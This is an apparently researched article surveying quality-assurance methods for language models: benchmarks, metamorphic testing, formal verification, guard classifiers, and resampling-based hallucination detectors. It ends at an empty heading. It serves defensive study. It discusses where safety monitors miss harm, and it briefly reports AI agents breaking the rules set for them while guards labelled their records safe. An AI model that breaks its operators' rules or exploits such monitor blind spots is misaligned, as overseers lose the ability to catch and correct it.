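# Quality assurance for large language models: existing techniques and what they leave unchecked

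## What it means to check a language model, and when a check can happen

Quality assurance for large language models is research on how to tell whether a model's output is true, harmless and correct. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers tune these parameters on huge amounts of text until the network predicts well what comes next. People use the models to answer medical questions, translate documents and write software, but the models still produce invented facts, abusive text and programs that fail. Methods for catching these failures come largely from software engineering and from work on earlier, much smaller neural networks. They fit language models imperfectly, mainly because of how the models produce text.

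### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes the prompt and the prefix, the part of the answer written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. At every token the model also computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers from which its last layer derives the probabilities.

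In an invented exchange, a user asks, "When did Mary Shelley publish Frankenstein?", and the model answers, "Mary Shelley published Frankenstein in 1820, when she was twenty." If each of the answer's ten words counts as one token, the sixth token is wrong, because the novel came out in January 1818. After "in", the model gave 1818 a probability of 0.55, 1820 a probability of 0.25, and 1823 and 1831 a probability of 0.10 each. It happened to sample 1820, and every later token then depended on a prefix that contained the mistake.

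The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a second user who asks the same question might well get the right year.

A language model can be checked at four stages. Before release, a developer can put the question in a test set and count how often the model gets the year wrong. When the prompt arrives, a filter can catch a dangerous request, but it doesn't help here because the question is harmless. While the model is writing, an online check can judge each prefix, though the text itself contains no error before the sixth token, when it reads only "Mary Shelley published Frankenstein in". Once the answer is complete, a post-generation check can judge all ten tokens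 and find that the end of the sentence contradicts the date, since Shelley was born in August 1797 and was no longer twenty in 1820. By then, the user has already read the wrong year if the application shows text as it is generated, and if the application holds the text back, the user has to wait. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) argued in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* that research had concentrated on finished answers and neglected the generation process.

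### Testing before release

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs to find the ones that make it fail. The tester needs an oracle, a way to tell a pass from a failure. For language models, the usual oracle is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, examined a popular collection of 76 benchmarks and found that 74 measured correctness, one measured fairness and one measured robustness to altered inputs. None covered privacy or security. Benchmarks can also be too small. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that failures can be so rare that testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a system, and few organisations can pay people to label that many.

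Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, works around the missing labels by comparing a system's outputs with one another. A tester who does not know the square of a large number still knows that its negative has the same square, so two different results reveal a bug. For language models, one such rule is that paraphrasing the input should not change the answer. *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) builds a framework around these rules and shows a case in which replacing words with synonyms changed whether a model classified a text as toxic.

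In a larger study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni asked GPT-4 whether a given hypothesis followed from a given premise. The model answered "neutral" (no clear logical link) to the original wording and "entailment" to a paraphrase. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so at least one of the two is wrong, and the test shows this without anyone supplying the correct answer. The team collected 191 rules of this kind from earlier research, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. On average, the models broke the rule in 18% of tests. The researchers inspected 937 of these violations by hand, and only about 62% were real faults in the model, by Terragni's account. The false positives typically occurred because the rewording had changed the meaning or because two different answers were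 both acceptable.

A paraphrase test also cannot expose a consistent mistake, because a model that wrongly answers 1820 to every wording of the question will pass. No set of tests, metamorphic or otherwise, covers everything that users will type after release. Xie and colleagues stress this limit, and Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give it as a reason to monitor models in use.

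### Proof, and how far it reaches

Formal verification aims to replace testing on examples with proof. A verification tool takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most conventional verification techniques were suited only to networks with up to thousands of neurons. The smallest of Meta's LLaMA models at that time had about 7 billion parameters.

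The tools have improved since, but the gap is still very wide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that thirteen tools attempted this year. One classic problem uses a set of networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified concern changes to the pixels of particular images.

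The competition's text benchmark shows the problem best. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the vectors into two classes. The tools try to prove that the classifier gives the right class throughout a region around each vector, but they don't check the language model that produces the vectors.

A narrower kind of proof works on full-size models. For a single prompt, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the answer satisfies some property. It builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished prefix. Finished answers that satisfy the property raise the lower bound, and those that violate it reduce the upper bound. In the Frankenstein case, if the first five tokens were certain, exploring the answers with 1818 would raise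 the lower bound from 0 towards 0.55, and exploring those with 1820 would reduce the upper bound from 1 towards 0.75.

The team ran this on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its tests of code security and toxicity took about two minutes per prompt. It had to cap answers at 16 or 32 tokens because the number of prefixes worth exploring grows with length. On the code-security task, 120 of 300 prompts for the largest model remained undecided. The value of the proof also depends on how the property is defined. "Not toxic" here means that a particular toxicity classifier scores the text below a threshold, so the proof does not rule out toxic text that the classifier misses. The method is progress for short answers to known prompts, but it cannot guarantee a chatbot's replies to everything its users ask. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, verifying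 a whole system remains impractical when the system contains a large language model.

### Watching the model at work

Runtime monitoring checks a system's current run rather than trying to cover every input. Engineers write a rule about events and their order, and a monitor compares each event with the rule as the system operates. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers language models natural candidates for runtime monitoring because their inner workings are opaque, their output is partly random and developers keep updating them. *SoK* describes one such tool, TemporalGuard, which translates conversation messages into simple true-or-false statements and checks rules about what must have happened earlier.

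That translation is the hard part. A monitor for a braking system compares a measured speed with a limit, but a monitor for the Frankenstein answer must estimate whether "1820" is true, and no sensor can measure that. Xie and colleagues similarly note that the states of a physical system have well-defined meanings, while strings of tokens and patterns of neural activity have no such direct counterpart in the world.

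Researchers produce the estimate, or act on it, in three main ways:

- A detector is a classifier that its developers train on labelled examples of a known kind of bad output; guard models, which label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy, belong here.
- An uncertainty estimate is a number, computed from the model's probabilities, hidden states or repeated answers (SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use repeated answers), that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong.
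- Self-correction has the model criticise its own answer and revise it.

Many uncertainty estimates are based on entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. The formula is $-\sum p \log_2 p$, which is zero when one outcome is certain. At the sixth token of the Frankenstein answer, entropy is about 1.6 bits, which suggests that the year may be wrong. But entropy would also be close to zero if the model put nearly all its probability on a wrong year.

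The information a check can use depends on its access to the model. Xie and colleagues call a method black-box if it uses only the prompt and the answer, grey-box if it also gets limited internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box if it can use everything, including weights and hidden states. Authors differ on where grey-box ends and white-box begins. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts hidden activations as grey-box and reserves "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

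A company can use all of this on its own model, but outsiders often cannot. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often have only black-box access. Grey-box access for ordinary customers also seems to have narrowed. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message a developer can expect when requesting token probabilities from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In a Google forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer describes getting the probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. These are individual developers' reports, not company policy documents, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse a method that depends on token probabilities. Deeper access also does not settle whether an answer is good. The survey *Software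 Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats even learned internal signals as fallible estimates that need calibration.

### What counts as an error, and how to count errors

Much of this literature uses "safety" in a far broader sense than the everyday one. Xie and colleagues apply it to truthful answers and the absence of toxic language, but also to translation quality (measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation) and to code that passes its tests at the first attempt. Schirmer and colleagues call a correct solution to a mathematics problem "safe" and a wrong one "unsafe". The Frankenstein answer would therefore be unsafe, although it endangers nobody. A high "safety" score may not measure harm at all, so it helps to check what the researchers labelled in each case.

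Whatever the label, the error measures are the same. Suppose a check goes through 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A false alarm is a flag on a good answer. The check flags 90 of the 900 good answers, so its false alarm rate is 10%. A missed detection is a bad answer that the check doesn't flag. It misses 20 of the 100 bad answers, so its missed detection rate is 20%. Recall, sometimes called power, is the share of bad answers that the check flags, which is 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are on bad answers, which is 80 of 170, or 47%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.59 here.

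Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common bad answers are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are bad, the same check, with the same two error rates, flags 8 bad answers and 99 good ones. Precision drops to about 7% and F1 to 0.14. Test sets often contain a much larger share of bad answers than everyday traffic does, so a check with a good F1 score in a paper can still cause many needless interruptions in use.

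Most checks output a score, and whether an answer is flagged depends on the threshold. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the check scores a random bad answer as worse than a random good one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. If the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", the AUC for the table is 0.85. AUC does not change with the share of bad answers, so it is useful for comparing methods, but an operator cannot use it alone to predict the number of false alarms at the threshold in use.

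An online check also needs a measure of detection delay, which is the fraction of a bad answer that has been generated when the alarm goes off. An alarm at the sixth of the ten Frankenstein tokens has a delay of 0.6. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the bad answers that the monitor catches, so a monitor that catches only the obvious early cases can have a short delay and a high missed detection rate. Checking every prefix also creates more chances for a false alarm, because a single flag interrupts a good answer. If a check wrongly flags one token in a thousand, and those mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of good answers that are 500 tokens long.

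## Guard models that classify the finished answer

The most direct post-generation check is to give a guard model the user's prompt and the finished answer. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which Todor Markov and colleagues described in 2023, was an early and influential detector of this kind. They defined categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, gathered labelled examples, and trained a model to score new text in each category. OpenAI still offers a successor, Omni-Moderation. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests Omni-Moderation alongside three open guards to audit how moderation models treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

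Also in 2023, Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, which *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits with pioneering the use of fine-tuned language models (models trained further on examples of one task) to check both prompts and answers. Llama Guard reads a list of six forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes its verdict as text. Later versions use a list of 13 hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and evaluated the models within the same list. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also reports whether the answer is a refusal. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written rule and compares the model's probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No", with 0.5 as the threshold for a violation.

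### Building a guard step by step

Alibaba's Qwen team describes the whole process in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Its guard for finished answers, Qwen3Guard-Gen, has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The team began with a policy that has eight categories for answers: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive falsehoods, and copyright violation. Each text gets the grade "safe" or "unsafe" if most people would grade it that way in most settings, and "controversial" if whether it is harmful depends on the context or on who is judging.

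The team collected about 1.19 million training examples from both people and language models. Of these, 59% were answers and the rest were prompts. To stop the guard from reacting to sentence patterns, the team paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Chat models rarely write unsafe answers, so the team generated these with a base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

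Several Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote. The votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labelled set. The team later used another Qwen model to clean up the labels, but a guard trained on these labels can still inherit errors that the Qwen models share.

Finally, the team fine-tuned its Qwen3 chat models on these examples. In use, the guard receives instructions, the list of categories and the conversation. It writes three lines: the grade, the categories the answer violates, and whether the answer refuses the request. The operator's software uses the grade to decide whether to show the answer.

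### Scores on finished answers

The Qwen team compared its guard with earlier ones on seven sets of English answers. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. The operator treats answers labelled "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

| Guard | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | Think | Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails | HarmBench | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
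| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 42.5 | 66.4 | 59.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 45.2 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 57.6 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 86.2 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 64.2 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), loose | 64.2 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 70.5 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 92.1 | 83.6 |

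HarmBench contains answers to requests for harmful behaviour, XSTest contains answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Think contains reasoning traces that the Qwen team had people label. The team's headline average for the 8B model is 83.9, calculated from the better-scoring mode on each dataset. An operator could not choose modes this way without knowing the right labels. The strict mode alone averages 83.6, so the choice raises the average by only 0.3 points here.

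Newer guards score close to this figure. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) collects the scores that developers reported on the six public datasets, leaving out Think. Qwen3Guard-Gen's 4B and 8B models both average 83.6, Mistral's Shieldstral (3B) 82.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) 80.9 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 guard (4B) 80.2. The team's own guard, HaloGuard 2.0, also averages 83.6 with only 0.8 billion parameters, while reading the answer token by token. However, the team chose its alarm thresholds on these same datasets and built part of its training data around errors that an earlier version made on them. The 4B version of its predecessor, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), averages 92.1, but on prompts rather than answers. *Exstill* (2026), which introduces a separate pair of guards, also finds Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B the strongest of six models.

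*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, reports a higher average across seven sets of answers, 85.7 against 83.6 for Qwen3Guard's strict mode. Much of the lead comes from one dataset, S-Eval, where XGuard scores 91.1 and Qwen3Guard 78.5. The XGuard team had adopted S-Eval's list of harms as its own policy and used S-Eval data in training. Without that dataset, XGuard averages 84.9 and Qwen3Guard's loose mode averages 85.9.

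### When datasets disagree about what is unsafe

Qwen3Guard's F1 scores differ far more between datasets than the leading guards' scores differ from one another. In strict mode, it scores 70.5 on SafeRLHF and 92.1 on XSTest. In the versions that Lenin and colleagues use, about 55% of SafeRLHF answers are unsafe, compared with about 18% of XSTest answers. This difference cannot explain the gap in scores, because a lower share of unsafe answers should make a high F1 score harder to reach.

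The Qwen team's main explanation is that datasets and guards follow different policies. For example, insults and offensive language are unethical acts under Qwen3Guard's policy, but under HaloGuard's, a rude answer is safe as long as it gives no harmful help. If annotators label a dataset under one of these policies, a guard that correctly applies the other will appear to make mistakes. The Qwen team saw this with WildGuard, which matched the labels of the Aegis dataset well but flagged too much on an OpenAI dataset with more permissive labels.

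Other teams have run into the same problem. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked samples from several datasets against a common policy and found labels that had to change from safe to unsafe or the reverse. It doesn't treat the original labels as wrong, since many reflect a different policy or a borderline case. The XGuard team relabelled its training data under one policy and discarded about 10% of it as inconsistent. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors that an intermediate version of their guard made on the six datasets. They attributed 18% to policy disagreement and 19% to mistaken labels, with some overlap, and called about two thirds genuine errors. They judged these cases against their own policy, so another team might divide them differently.

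Policy probably doesn't fully explain the SafeRLHF scores, though. Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2 on this dataset in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, but 88.9 in *YuFeng-XGuard* and 88.6 in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3Guard's 8B model similarly rises from 70.5 to about 90 in both later papers. The guards did not change, so the teams most likely used different parts of SafeRLHF or converted its labels differently. F1 scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when the dataset has the same name.

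### How the "controversial" label is made

Few examples in the training data were clearly controversial, so the Qwen team had to find more. To do this, it relied on the fact that the mix of safe and unsafe training examples affects which texts a model flags. In the team's early experiments, doubling the share of safe examples made a model pass some borderline texts it had previously flagged.

The team split its training data into two halves. On one half, it trained some models with extra safe examples and others with extra unsafe examples, then had them all label the other half. Where the two kinds of model agreed, the text kept their label. Where they disagreed, it became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure, so that no model labelled its own training examples. (The technical report contradicts itself on one detail: it calls the models with extra safe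 examples "strict", although by the team's own experiment they should be the lenient ones.)

The label therefore measures how close a text lies to the model's own dividing line, which is only a rough substitute for disagreement among people. If a company and its regulator disagree about whether a piece of medical advice is safe, but both kinds of model confidently classify it as safe, the guard won't learn to mark it as controversial.

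The choice of mode affects scores much more for prompts than for answers. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the 8B model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive dataset the order reverses, with 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. For answers, the choice changes the score on SafeRLHF by about six points and on every other dataset by less than two. The Qwen team also notes that policies disagree more about prompts than about answers, and suggests this is because some dataset makers allow a borderline prompt that the model may still answer safely, while others want to block it.

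Strict mode makes the guard stricter about all borderline content, so an operator can't use the setting to be strict about weapons and lenient about insults.

### Which mistakes guards make

An F1 score does not show whether a guard mostly raises false alarms or mostly misses harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures the two errors separately. The benchmark takes about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven existing datasets and runs every model on the same items. Hu left out one dataset about everyday moral judgements when comparing the four guards with general-purpose models, because the guards were never meant to make such judgements.

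| | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

The guards flag harmless content less often than ordinary chat models that have only been instructed to moderate. For ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, this is partly because they flag little content overall. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 texts are harmful. At these rates, Llama Guard 3 would miss about 35 of them and flag about 475 harmless texts, while WildGuard would miss about 11 and flag about 1,300 harmless texts. The better choice depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many people are available to review the flags.

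The last column shows calibration error, which measures how far the guards' confidence is from their accuracy. If a guard is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 90 of them should be right. The calculation groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that were correct, so zero is ideal. The guards have lower error than the general-purpose models, all of which were overconfident. Hu could cut the general-purpose models' error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size by fitting a single correction factor to each model. This made the probabilities more accurate but changed none of the verdicts, so a model that missed half of the harmful items still missed them.

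These figures have two limitations. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with two of the datasets, which probably makes their results look better than they should. Also, most of the items are prompts, social media posts or single statements, and only a minority are finished answers. Qwen3Guard was not tested.

Lek and colleagues did test calibration, and found an average error of 0.138, against 0.088 for their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. It hides some of the answer's tokens and measures how well the model can restore them, once assuming the answer is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption leads to the better restoration, rather than a label read directly off the model. This is meant to make the guard account for the whole text instead of reacting to a few suspicious words.

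That weakness showed up in a test on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard correctly passed 77% of them, Qwen3Guard's 8B model 80% and LLaDA-Guard 88%. LLaDA-Guard also has the best average F1 score in the paper, but half of the datasets in that average contain only prompts. On the three datasets of answers, WildGuard averages 90.4 and LLaDA-Guard 89.3.

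### Failures that nobody listed

All of these guards depend on someone having identified kinds of bad output and collected examples of them. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), categories fixed in advance largely determine what Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard treat as unsafe. A guard that works as designed still lets through errors outside those categories. Under Qwen3Guard's policy, the false answer that Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1820 should count as safe, because the policy covers only deliberate falsehoods that could deceive the public or cause social harm. A program that crashes should also count as safe.

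Guards also miss harms that lie closer to their categories. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu found that it missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 types. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 often labelled records of AI agents at work as safe, even though the agents had clearly broken the rules set for them. A guard can also do poorly on a category it covers. When the Qwen team tested whether its guard could name the right category, the guard did worst on copyright violations, which are rare in the data.

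Several newer guards let the operator write the moderation policy. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) treats moderation as a yes-or-no question about a text under that policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Shieldstral a policy for the social network Bluesky and asked it about each post ten times, once for each type of harm. The study labelled each post with the highest-scoring type, or "safe" if no score reached 0.5.

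This works better for adding new rules than for changing existing ones. The XGuard team tested its guard in a simulated online shop with new rules, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The guard caught 84% of violations, and 99% of its flags were right. When the team instead widened or narrowed existing categories, only 65% of the flags were right, apparently because the definitions from the guard's training still influenced its decisions.

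*LPG* (2026) ran a sharper test of this by taking texts that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. So specialised training can make a guard worse at following the policy it is given. Even a guard that followed every written rule perfectly would catch a failure only if someone had thought of the relevant rule beforehand.

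The Qwen team also acknowledges that its guard may flag some groups' language too often because of biases in the training data, takes little account of local laws and customs, and, like other guards, can fail when users disguise harmful content. Qwen3Guard-Gen needs the complete answer, so the team also built Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks an answer as it is being generated.

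## Asking the model again after it has answered

SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and self-correction work by sending the model more requests and using its responses. Unlike guard models, they need neither a policy nor labelled examples of bad output.

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both assume that a model's answers to the same question should agree on a fact that training has fixed firmly, and differ when the model is guessing. Self-correction assumes instead that the model can find faults in a finished answer that it could not avoid while writing it.

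### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a check for models that return only text. Software splits the finished answer into sentences and sends the original prompt to the model again, 20 times in the paper's experiments, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Another model then judges whether each new answer supports each sentence of the first one. Support counts as 0, lack of support as 1 and an unclear verdict as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 13 of the 20 new answers fail to support "Mary Shelley published Frankenstein in 1820" and the other 7 support it, that sentence scores 0.65.

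The team also tried comparison methods that need less computation. One uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a new answer contradicts the sentence. Another only counts words and gives a sentence a high score if one of its words rarely appears in the new answers.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, most of them people. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found false information in 73% of them. The table compares three versions of SelfCheckGPT with two scores computed from GPT-3's token probabilities.

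| Method | Finding any inaccuracy | Finding major inaccuracies in partly true passages | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| Highest token entropy in the sentence | 85.8 | 32.4 | 52.5 |
| Least likely token in the sentence | 87.5 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
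| SelfCheckGPT, judging model | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |

The first two columns of numbers give the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. The score for random guessing on this measure is the percentage of sentences that are bad, rather than 50, so these figures are not comparable with AUC. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which weakened the entropy baseline.

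Manakul and colleagues also compared this kind of self-agreement with real evidence by replacing the 20 new answers with the opening paragraph of the actual Wikipedia article. The judging model's score for finding any inaccuracy hardly changed, at 93.6, but its score on partly true passages rose from 53.2 to 65.3. The new answers were therefore almost as useful as the Wikipedia paragraph when much of a passage was invented, but much less useful for finding a false sentence among true ones.

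Also, when a sentence mixes true and false facts, a single score can't show which are false. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores each fact instead. It performs about as well as the leading sampling methods, and its feedback on individual facts leads to better corrections than feedback on whole sentences.

### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about France's capital with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so there are only two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is 0.33.

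The software first samples several answers to the question. It then compares each in turn with one member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if the two answers entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. Otherwise it starts a new group. "She published it in January 1818" and "She published it in 1818" don't match, because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first. The comparison includes the question, so that "1818" on its own can match a full sentence.

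Finally, the software computes the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to it has meaning $c$. Software with access to token probabilities can estimate $P(c \mid x)$ by adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group. For models that return only text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use a "discrete" version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), which estimates $P(c \mid x)$ as the share of samples in the group. They found it worked about as well.

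Suppose ten answers about *Frankenstein* split into five for 1818, three for 1820 and two for 1831. The discrete version gives

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers are 1820, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were correct.

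The score of 1.03 applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a user who received "1818" and a user who received "1820" would get the same warning. SelfCheckGPT compares the new answers with a particular sentence, so it can give the two users different scores. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out this difference between uncertainty methods, which matters to anyone deciding which answer to withhold.

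The grouping can also be wrong. When Kuhn's team checked 300 answers by hand, its entailment classifier agreed with the human labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service for which some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

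### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with ten samples per question. For the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy reached an AUC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.9 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Just counting the meanings gave an AUC of 0.79, so grouping the samples by meaning provided much of the signal.

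In a broader 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790. Entropy computed from the same models' token probabilities, with every wording treated as a separate outcome, scored 0.691. A classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

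Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person can both be accurate and still mention different facts. For 21 biographies written by GPT-4, the software broke each text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. Overall, semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly did. But when the software discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims, one version of direct questioning left a slightly more accurate set.

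### When every sample repeats the mistake

Farquhar's team designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and excluded errors that a model has learned consistently from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that exclusion limits error detection.

They drew 15 extra samples for each question a model had answered wrongly. They called an error consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested each detection method on two sets of answers, one mixing correct answers with consistent errors and the other mixing correct answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUC across four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and a set of science questions called SciQ.

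| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy is among the best methods for detecting inconsistent errors and the worst for detecting consistent ones. Its AUC on consistent errors can fall below 0.5, because some correct answers vary in meaning and consistent errors hardly do. If every consistent error scored zero and a fifth of the correct answers scored above zero, the AUC would be 0.40.

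Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow this pattern, resampling will miss a growing share of their errors. Kang and colleagues note, however, that lowering the sampling randomness makes a model repeat itself whether or not it is right, so some errors that look consistent at one setting might vary at another.

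A second model can help because models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states and combined its score with the score from the original model's probe. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped slightly. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the SciQ questions, its own probe had an AUC of 0.825 on consistent errors, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879. Unlike SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, this method needs labelled answers to train the probes.

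### Newer models and harder tasks

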